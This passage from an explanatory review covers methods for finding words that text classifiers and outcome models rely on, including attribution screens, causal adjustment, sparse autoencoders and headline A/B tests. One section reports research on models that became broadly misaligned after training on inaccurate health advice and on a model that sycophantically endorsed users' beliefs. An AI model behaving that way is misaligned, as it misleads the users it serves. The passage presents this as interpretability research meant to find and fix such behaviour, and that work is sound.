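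Du and colleagues applied both measures to a BERT-based classifier on two tasks. In MNLI, the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. For each training example, they checked whether the words with the highest integrated gradients were among the top 5 per cent by local mutual information.

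| Share of examples with a match | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| At least one of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| At least one of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that models rely too heavily on words that correlate with a label. The numbers alone don't establish this, because the paper doesn't report how often randomly chosen words would fall in the top 5 per cent. That list consists largely of stop-words, punctuation and numbers, which make up much of any text. If 30 per cent of the words in a typical example were on the list, three words picked at random would include at least one of them 66 per cent of the time, the same as the result for MNLI.

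They also applied integrated gradients only to the part of the network after BERT, so the scores are for vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words.

Better evidence comes from using the matches in training. They retrained the model with less confident target labels for examples in which one of the top two words matched. Accuracy on a harder set of MNLI examples rose from 75.4 to 76.6 per cent. When they used a related shortcut score assigned to examples at random, accuracy fell to 73.7 per cent. Combining importance and correlation had evidently captured some information about the examples, though the improvement was small.

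Bihani and Rayz, in *The Reliability Paradox* (2025), used the same two measures on five models and eight datasets. They called a prediction shortcut-driven if its top three words by integrated gradients were among the 5 per cent of words most correlated with the predicted label. Between 51 and 97 per cent of predictions were shortcut-driven, depending on the model and dataset. But in "This is awesome!", both "awesome" and the exclamation mark count as shortcuts, even though "awesome" states the writer's opinion.

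In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure on a known shortcut, the numerical ratings such as "6/10" that appear in some IMDB reviews. They fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 others with ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9 per cent of the predictions, and replacing it with the most extreme rating for the opposite verdict changed 38 per cent, so the model used the ratings at least some of the time.

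They then checked whether the five highest-scoring tokens included a number from 1 to 10. They did in 64 per cent of the reviews using gradients with respect to the input, 78 per cent using integrated gradients, and 1.7 per cent using random scores. The five tokens most strongly associated with a label in the training data included one rating when association was measured by pointwise mutual information (the logarithm in the formula above). They included no ratings when it was measured by the statistic from *Competency Problems*, although the top ten did.

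These results don't show that importance is a better screen than correlation. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the importance measures, which they applied to 100 reviews chosen because they contained the shortcut, whereas the correlation measures covered all the words in the training data. In an ordinary importance screen, the ratings would first have to occur in enough texts to pass the minimum count.

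Pezeshkpour and colleagues came closer to the full procedure in a test on toxic tweets. Integrated gradients marked full stops and "the", among other tokens, as important in misclassified tweets, and the correlation measures also ranked these two highly. Masking them changed the prediction in about 12 and 13 per cent of the tweets that contained them, compared with 1.8 per cent for a random token. This confirmed that the model used two tokens with no obvious bearing on toxicity.

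### Comparing datasets instead of correlating

To find shortcuts, Wang and colleagues replaced the correlation screen with a comparison between datasets. They reasoned that "good" should be important in any kind of review, while "Spielberg" should be important only in film reviews.

Their importance measure was attention from the classification token in BERT's last layer. They averaged it over heads, multiplied it by the probability of the predicted label, made it negative for negative predictions, and averaged the results over texts. The signs favour tokens from positive predictions, and the highest-ranked words in film reviews were praise, such as "terrific" and "heartfelt". Positive and negative scores for "not" would tend to cancel out.

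The researchers next ran the same model on a second dataset, rescaled the token scores from each dataset to lie between 0 and 1, and ranked tokens by the difference. This step also keeps legitimate words that suit only one kind of review, such as "delicious" for restaurants, so they replaced each remaining token with synonyms and measured the model's accuracy again. A large change in accuracy suggested that the model was using the token as a shortcut, since a synonym should not change the true label.

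Three crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 tokens determined the sentiment of sample sentences. The table shows the percentage of tokens they considered shortcuts after each step.

| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After replacing synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Yelp reviews | 18 | 30 | 56 |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78 | 100 | 100 |

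Replacing synonyms helped most with film reviews, where comparing datasets had achieved little. The kitchen reviews were an easy case because attention alone gave high weight to brand names and utensils. Using integrated gradients instead of attention gave similar final results, with 34 per cent for film reviews and 60 per cent for Yelp. The study didn't try attention gradients. The crowd workers judged only the meaning of the words, so these percentages don't measure how many of the model's shortcuts the method missed.

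A case with a known answer gives some idea of how well the method works. The model had to distinguish surgeons from physicians in biographies selected so that gender was a strong clue. Of 12 gendered words that a sound model should ignore, such as "she" and "mr.", the method placed 9 in its top 50.

A researcher looking for hypotheses about an outcome could reverse the comparison and keep the words that remain important in a second dataset. But *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) objects that words with a legitimate effect can also mislead a model, as "good" can in "not good".

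Their own method can find combinations of words. It masks a text's tokens from lowest to highest integrated gradients until the prediction changes. The tokens left just before the change, such as "don't" and "like", form a pattern. The method then measures how the model performs on texts from another source that contain the pattern, if there are at least 100 such texts.

They found that a RoBERTa model that classified pairs of sentences used the word "not" as a shortcut. When the second sentence contained "not" and the model predicted a contradiction, it was right 94.5 per cent of the time on the original dataset. On a harder dataset, its F1 for such pairs was 55.6 points below its overall score. Du and colleagues explain that the people who wrote these sentence pairs often used negation to create contradictions. "Not" would therefore pass a correlation screen here, although it fails one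 in balanced film reviews.

### Adjusting for the rest of the text

Even a correlation that holds in new data may be due to other words that tend to appear in the same texts. In *Using Text-Based Causal Inference to Disentangle Factors Influencing Online Review Ratings*, Li, Culotta and Mattei (2026) tried to correct for this in 677,210 reviews of American schools. For example, they wanted to know how much lower a school's average rating is when its reviews mention bullying, compared with similar schools whose reviews don't.

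They used CausalBERT, a model with three outputs. From the reviews that don't mention bullying, it predicts whether other reviews of the school do, what the school's rating would be if they did, and what it would be if they didn't. The simplest estimate of the effect is the average difference between the two predicted ratings:

$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\hat Q(1,X_i)-\hat Q(0,X_i)\bigr]$$

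Here $X_i$ is the remaining text about school $i$, and $\hat Q(1,X_i)$ and $\hat Q(0,X_i)$ are the school's predicted ratings with and without bullying. For their main results, Li and colleagues used a version that also accounts for how likely each school was to have reviews that mention bullying.

Schools with such reviews were rated 0.26 standard deviations lower before adjustment and 0.16 lower after it. For praise of academic performance, the difference shrank from 0.87 to 0.66. Other settings of the model gave adjusted estimates closer to the unadjusted ones, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

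To see which words the model used for the adjustment, Li and colleagues listed the tokens with the most attention at the classification token and removed those that also ranked highly in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT that makes no such adjustment. They tested this on data with a planted confounder, something related to both bullying and ratings. They added sentences about academic difficulties to the reviews of one group of schools and varied how well group membership predicted bullying. When it predicted bullying 90 per cent of the time, 67 per cent of the listed tokens came from the added sentences. That share fell to 62 per cent when the prediction rate was 80 per cent, and to 5 per cent when it was 50 per cent, where group membership was unrelated to bullying.

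The comparison shows that attention can reveal a strong confounder. It doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment, because the baseline DistilBERT model didn't have CausalBERT's fine-tuning. Some tokens may have been listed only because CausalBERT had learned to predict ratings. Comparing CausalBERT with a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on ratings alone would separate that effect from the effect of the adjustment.

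A similarly adjusted correlation could replace the plain one in step 7. It would remove "Tuesday" from the list if Tuesday stories were popular because of their subjects and the rest of the text revealed those subjects.

### What passing both screens means

A token that passes both screens correlates with the outcome in texts the model wasn't trained on and, to the extent that the importance scores are faithful, affects the model's predictions. It may still have no effect on the outcome. For example, the newspaper could put "exclusive" on its front-page stories, which readers click on because of their position. The word would then correlate with clicks in both the training and held-out headlines. Splitting the data protects against chance correlations but not against a confounder that affects the whole dataset. Checking whether the correlation holds in another newspaper's headlines would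 be a harder test.

Passing both screens is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because the model learned to use the token from the same kind of correlation that the correlation screen measures. The importance screen adds that the model relied on this token even though the other words were available.

### Seeds, correlated words and weak models

A different random seed changes the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so repeating step 2 with one can produce a model that relies on different words. Fine-tuning five models with different seeds and keeping only the tokens that rank highly in at least four removes tokens that are important in only one model.

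This rule can fail when words are correlated. Suppose "Steven" and "Spielberg" always appear together, and each model relies on one of the two names at random. The chance that the same name is important in at least four of five models is 37.5 per cent, so more often than not neither name would reach the shortlist, even though every model used one of them. Grouping words that usually occur together, then counting the models that rely on each group, avoids this.

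Poor accuracy is harder to correct for. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models before and after fine-tuning on a three-label task similar to MNLI. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B was right 31 per cent of the time, and masking every word of the input changed none of its predictions. It favoured one label almost regardless of the text, so no ranking of the words could have been informative.

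After fine-tuning, masking every word changed 69 per cent of Mistral's predictions. Masking only the words with the highest product of input and gradient changed 41 per cent, while masking the same number of random words changed 27 per cent. Masking can change many predictions even when a model's accuracy is low. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B was right only 38 per cent of the time, but masking the whole input changed 79 per cent of its predictions.

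Fine-tuning may make important words harder to find. Before fine-tuning, Mistral was already 90 per cent accurate at identifying medical occupations from biographies, and masking its highest-scoring words changed 28 per cent of its predictions. After fine-tuning, masking changed 17 per cent. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned additional clues and didn't have to rely on the masked ones. Such a model may rely on so many words that few of them stand out in an importance screen.

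A model doesn't have to reach a fixed accuracy. Clicks depend on a story's picture and position as well as its headline, so 60 per cent might be close to the best that any model can do from the words alone. It is useful to compare the model with a second one fine-tuned on headlines with shuffled labels. If the two models' most important tokens are largely the same, the importance screen is probably picking up general features of the language or the pretrained model, and few words on the shortlist will be related to clicks.

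## Testing the hypotheses that survive

Researchers can test the model by changing a text, or a component inside the model, and recording how the prediction changes. To test real-world effects, they randomly assign people to texts that differ in one feature and record how the outcome changes. The newspaper ultimately needs the real-world test because it wants to know what readers will do, but testing the model is cheaper and can show whether the importance scores behind the shortlist were right.

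### How a word can pass one test and fail the other

Eshuijs and colleagues found clear evidence that their model used actor names to judge film reviews. Inserting a name that pointed to the wrong verdict lowered its accuracy by 33 points on average.

To test whether an actor's name affects the sentiment that people, rather than the model, find in a review, a researcher could show half of a group of readers a harsh review that mentions Morgan Freeman, show the other half the same review with a different actor's name, and ask everyone whether the critic liked the film. Both halves should give much the same answers, which would indicate that the name has little effect, because a review that calls the film a dreadful mess is negative whoever stars in it.

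The researcher has to measure the same outcome the model was trained to predict. If the researcher asked readers whether they wanted to see the film, Freeman's name might well affect their answers, but that would support a new hypothesis about readers' interest, not the original one about the critic's verdict.

Conversely, a word may still affect readers when a test finds that it has no effect on the model, since the model may rely on another word that usually appears with it.

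### Removing candidate features from a model

Some tests edit the input text, as Wang and colleagues did when they replaced tokens with synonyms. Others intervene inside the model, as Maka and colleagues did when they forced attention heads to attend to a chosen word. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a method of the second type with five stages: state the hypotheses in advance, extract candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under changed conditions, and measure how well the features would work as monitors in practice.

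Munigety tried the method on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Across such sentences, the right name's logit was on average about 3.7 higher than the wrong name's. A sparse autoencoder trained on 2,000 such sentences split the model's internal vectors into 1,024 features. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active when the name was the right answer and only weakly active when it was the wrong one.

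Until then, the evidence was only correlational. Munigety then removed the ten most selective features one at a time. This lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when the feature's name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Removing fifteen features at once lowered the average difference from 3.71 to 3.33, and the right name still had the higher logit in 98 per cent of the sentences.

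Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary, because the model has redundant ways of finding it. But the experiment with fifteen features is weak evidence of redundancy. The ten most selective features each belonged to a different name, so for a sentence about Mary, the experiment mostly removed features for other names, which had hardly affected the answer. Removing several features for the same name would be a better test.

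The most selective features didn't have the largest effects. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active when the name was the right answer as when it was the wrong one, but removing it caused a drop of only 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" was 19 times as active, and removing it caused a drop of 1.16 logits. Across the ten features, the correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56. With so few features, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time. The result gives no support for ranking features by selectivity, but it doesn't establish that highly selective features matter less.

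Rewording the sentences ("it was Tom who handed a drink to") left the features active but cut the average effect of removing them from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. (The 0.89 is higher than the corresponding figure in the first experiment.) A researcher who removes "secret" from one style of headline should therefore repeat the test on other styles before concluding that the model generally uses the word.

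### Shortlisting by attribution, then steering

OpenAI researchers have used a gradient-based shortlist in much the same way as an importance screen. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, wanted to know which internal features made a model misbehave. Their sparse autoencoders typically have about two million features, too many to test individually. They therefore estimated the effect of resetting each feature to its average level:

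$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's internal vector at token $t$, $\bar a$ is the average vector over many prompts, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the model's error on a given answer. A positive score means the feature made the answer more likely. Like gradient-weighted attention, the formula multiplies a gradient by the distance to a baseline, but its baseline is an average instead of zero.

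The first case was a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave more widely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt. They kept the 100 features whose scores differed most between the two kinds of answer. They then steered the model with each feature, by adding its direction to the internal vectors or subtracting it while the model wrote, and had GPT-5 grade the results.

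For comparison, they steered with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and a well-behaved one. The attribution shortlist contained more features that could change the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case, which used 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. One feature, associated with provocative language, ranked first by attribution in both cases. Steering with it increased misaligned behaviour by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent.

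This is good evidence for choosing candidates by their estimated effect instead of by how much their activity differs. It doesn't show how many effective features the shortlist missed, because finding out would require steering with many of the features left off it. Steering was enough to answer the question because the outcome was the model's own behaviour. When the outcome is what readers click on, a successful test on the model doesn't show the effect on readers.

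### Testing hypotheses on readers

News sites run A/B tests on headlines by showing different versions to random groups of visitors and comparing the click rates. Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words That Work*, used more than 60,000 headlines and over 32,000 A/B tests to generate hypotheses about what engages readers. Their procedure combined language models, machine learning and psychology experiments. They then tested some of the hypotheses on 1,600 A/B tests and more than 5,000 social media posts that they hadn't used to generate them.

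Describing physical reactions significantly increased engagement, while focusing on the positive side of human behaviour decreased it. Referring to multimedia, such as videos or GIFs, had a significant effect in both domains but in opposite directions. The audiences may have responded differently, or the posts may have differed in other ways, since an ordinary collection of posts lacks the random assignment of an A/B test.

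*Linguistic effects on news headline success* reserved data for the final test and also published its hypotheses in advance as a registered report. The hypotheses came from earlier research and an exploratory part of a headline dataset.

Testing small effects takes many readers. Upworthy, a news site that ran 32,488 A/B tests between 2013 and 2015, has made its data available to researchers. Lemaire, Yin and Netzer, in *Words That Matter*, analysed the tests in which only the headline varied. Each version had about 3,577 views on average and a click rate of about 1.06 per cent. If $p$ is the click rate and $d$ the difference to be detected, the number of readers needed in each group is roughly

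$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent level. For a difference of 0.1 percentage points, $n$ is about 168,000. At Upworthy's traffic, the newspaper would have to combine tests on about 47 stories for each hypothesis, and more if the effect varied between stories.

### Why changing one word often changes others

Lemaire and colleagues give an example of two headlines about the same policy. One begins with "outrage", refers to threatened jobs and has a click rate of 6 per cent. The other refers to better job security and has a click rate of 3 per cent. Random assignment can show that the first headline attracts more clicks, but not that "outrage" is the reason, because several other words differ too.

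Such differences are hard to avoid. A headline that uses the word "outrage" also has to say what the outrage is about, and replacing a noun with a verb can require rewriting the sentence. Lemaire and colleagues compared 128,390 pairs of Upworthy headlines in which only one headline contained words from a chosen group. The headlines in each pair differed by 17.7 words on average.

The cleanest solution is to write pairs of headlines that differ only in the feature under test. One Upworthy pair differed only in whether the headline began with "watch". Laboratory studies often use such pairs, but each study usually covers only one or two features. For broader hypotheses, an editor can write several headlines with the feature and several without it for each of many stories, so that other differences tend to average out. This works only if those differences don't consistently accompany the feature.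 If every headline that withheld information were also shorter, the experiment would test both changes at once.

Lemaire and colleagues instead adjusted for the other words statistically. They used a version of CausalBERT, the model that Li and colleagues applied to school reviews. If $X$ is the rest of the text and other known facts, $\hat Q(1,X)$ and $\hat Q(0,X)$ are the predicted outcomes with and without the target words, and $\hat e(X)$ is the predicted probability that a text contains them, the estimated effect is

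$$\hat\tau=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat Q(1,X_i)-\hat Q(0,X_i)+\frac{T_i\,(Y_i-\hat Q(1,X_i))}{\hat e(X_i)}-\frac{(1-T_i)(Y_i-\hat Q(0,X_i))}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\right]$$

where $Y_i$ is the actual outcome and $T_i$ is 1 if the text contains the target words and 0 otherwise. The first two terms give the predicted effect, and the other two correct it for the model's errors. With enough data, the estimate approaches the true effect if either the predicted outcomes or the predicted probabilities are accurate, provided that $X$ includes everything that influences both the choice of words and the outcome.

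In a test with real headlines and simulated outcomes, the true effect of time words was 1. Adverbs also affected the simulated outcomes and often appeared in the same headlines. The adjusted estimates stayed between 0.9 and 1.1, while the simple difference in averages rose above 2 when adverbs affected the outcomes most strongly.

On the actual click rates, the methods often disagreed. The word groups came from Banerjee and Urminsky, who had used headline experiments to test psychological theories about language. The table gives the estimated effects of five groups in percentage points.

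| Word group | Simple difference | Adjusted with standard text vectors | Adjusted with CausalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual language | 0.075 | 0.003 | 0.107 |
| Morality | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.074 |
| Second person ("you") | 0.000 | −0.012 | −0.071 |
| Secret | 0.107 | 0.004 | −0.119 |
| Present | −0.024 | −0.054 | −0.152 |

The average click rate is 1.06 per cent, so an effect of 0.107 percentage points is a relative increase of about 10 per cent. For a shortlist containing "secret" and "hidden", such words would appear to help, make no difference or do harm, depending on which of the three methods is used. The simple difference is the least reliable because it compares headlines from different stories. The other two methods account for which A/B test each headline came from.

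Lemaire and colleagues argue for the CausalBERT estimates partly because they agree better with earlier, mostly experimental research. The correlation was a modest 0.33, compared with 0.20 for standard text vectors and 0.08 for the simple difference. The estimates also stayed stable when more of the other words changed, though this doesn't show that they are correct. The most direct check uses pairs that differ by one word, and there the CausalBERT estimates were close to the measured differences. For "secret", a new experiment with closely matched headlines would be more convincing than any of the three estimates.

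When nobody has randomised the texts, the method must also adjust for other differences between them. Lemaire and colleagues applied it to requests for classroom donations and personal loans. After adjustment, they estimated that thanking readers in advance raised the chance of full funding by 6.9 percentage points for classroom projects and 9.5 points for loans, compared with unadjusted differences of 3.0 and −2.4 points. For words such as "you", the adjusted estimates were 3.4 and 21.7 points, compared with unadjusted differences of 0.7 and −1.0.

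The estimate of 21.7 points depends almost entirely on the adjustment. Borrowers who address lenders directly may differ in ways that neither their texts nor the recorded financial details reveal. The same kind of word also had a negative estimated effect on headline clicks, so a result from loan requests is a poor basis for advice to editors.

### Why a good predictor isn't an explanation

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes three claims about a language model used to study human decisions. The claim that it predicts what people choose requires accuracy on new cases. The claim that it gives plausible reasons for their choices requires people to find those reasons convincing. The claim that it explains the choices requires evidence that the account matches what produced them.

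A system can meet the first two standards without meeting the third. One model could predict clicks from any correlation in the data, and another could write a persuasive reason for each prediction. If the first model relied on the word "secret", the second might generate the explanation that readers are curious about hidden information, even if they clicked because of the stories' position on the page.

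Wang asks researchers who offer an explanation to state what it is about, rule out weaker accounts, choose a test suited to the claim and limit the conclusion to the cases tested. To test the curiosity hypothesis, the newspaper could randomly assign readers to a headline that withholds the secret or one that contains the word "secret" but reveals the answer. If curiosity is the reason, the second headline should attract fewer clicks. If both do equally well, the word itself or the story's subject is a more likely reason.

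Prediction alone is enough for some purposes, such as choosing the better of two finished headlines. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, argues that a model of the mechanism is more useful when people want to change an outcome or apply a finding in a new setting. The reversal in Batista and Ross's results illustrates this, because advice about multimedia based on a model that only predicted engagement in one domain would be bad advice in the other.

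Liang also describes a measure of how much of the predictable variation a simple theory captures, called completeness:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{theory}}}{\text{Err}_{\text{baseline}}-\text{Err}_{\text{best}}}$$

A flexible machine-learning model can stand in for the best possible predictor. Suppose guessing misclassifies 50 per cent of headlines, the newspaper's fine-tuned model misclassifies 40 per cent, and a rule based on the hypotheses that survived testing misclassifies 46 per cent. The rule achieves 4 of the model's 10 percentage points of improvement over guessing, so the completeness is 0.4 and the hypotheses miss most of what the model has learned. A high value would show that the hypotheses account for most of the model's predictive success, but not that they are causal.

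### Finding hypotheses with sparse autoencoders

An alternative to the token shortlist is to start from readable features instead of a fine-tuned model. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) object in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* that the internal units of fine-tuned models are often hard to interpret. Their method, HypotheSAEs, first trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts without using the outcomes. It then selects features with Lasso, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero. Finally, a language model compares texts where a selected feature is active with texts where it is inactive and describes how they differ.

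For headlines, this produced hypotheses such as "mentions being surprised or shocked", which was associated with more engagement, and "asks a question directly to the reader", which was associated with less. Across three real datasets of headlines, political speeches and restaurant reviews, 45 of 60 hypotheses were statistically significant, compared with 24 from the best competing method.

A description may match its feature only roughly. Movva and colleagues define the separation score $S$ of a feature as the difference in average outcome between texts with and without it. If $Z$ is the feature and $\hat Z$ its description, they prove for outcomes between 0 and 1 that

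$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\Pr[Z=0])}$$

Precision and recall measure how well the description and the feature pick out the same texts. Suppose each applies to 10 per cent of headlines and the feature has a separation score of 0.10. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.056, so the description must have a score of at least 0.044. If both are 0.90, the right-hand side is 0.11, which is more than the feature's score, so the description is no longer guaranteed a positive score. It may still predict clicks, but the researcher has to test it separately.

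Movva and colleagues' objection applies less to gradient-weighted attention, which scores readable tokens instead of internal units. HypotheSAEs' features can represent ideas that no single word expresses, such as asking the reader a question, so the researcher doesn't have to group words into hypotheses by hand. But the selected features show only what a simple linear model relies on, not what a fine-tuned model uses, and their association with the outcome is still a correlation.

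*Position*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends combining such large-scale hypothesis generation with equally large-scale testing.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) extends HypotheSAEs to patterns that differ between groups of texts. It cites earlier work in which references to national parks predicted a politician's party. The parks aren't an inherently partisan subject, but public land is unevenly distributed among American states, so the references partly reflected where politicians came from.

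One of Xu and colleagues' methods subtracts each group's average from both the features and the outcomes, then gives small groups more weight. In a synthetic test where the relevant group was rare, this raised the F1 score for recovering the planted differences from 0.23 to 0.53. A second method adds the product of each feature and a group label to the regression. It was the only method to recover differences that changed direction between groups. For example, if multimedia references raised engagement in headlines and lowered it equally in posts, the correlation across the combined data could be zero, but the second method could still detect the pattern. Both methods require the researcher to choose the groups in advance, so neither accounts for a confounder the researcher didn't consider.

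### When the language model has already seen the data

Pretraining can introduce another error into both approaches. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, warn that a test on supposedly new texts is misleading if the language model saw them during its own training. They call this training leakage and argue that it also affects hypothesis generation, which they treat as a kind of prediction problem. Splitting the newspaper's headlines into training and reserved sets doesn't prevent it, because pretraining happened before the split.

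Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills introduced in the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. It also predicted correctly whether a bill would pass the House 91.2 per cent of the time. This accuracy is poor evidence of leakage, since always predicting failure would have been right 92.6 per cent of the time. The exact completions are stronger evidence, although some bill descriptions follow standard formulas that a model could guess.

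In a similar test with 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, GPT-4o completed 60 exactly. Telling it to ignore later information didn't help, as exact completions fell only to 330 for the bills and rose to 73 for the headlines.

In a headline study, a model that had memorized which stories were popular might rely on a name that identified the story. The name could then pass the importance screen without affecting readers. To prevent this, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using a model with fixed, published parameters and testing it only on texts that appeared after its release. Confidential documents can also work if they were never public. A random sample from a known collection supports conclusions about that collection, but those conclusions may not apply to future headlines. In an A/B test with newly written headlines, the model's training data can't include the texts or the clicks.
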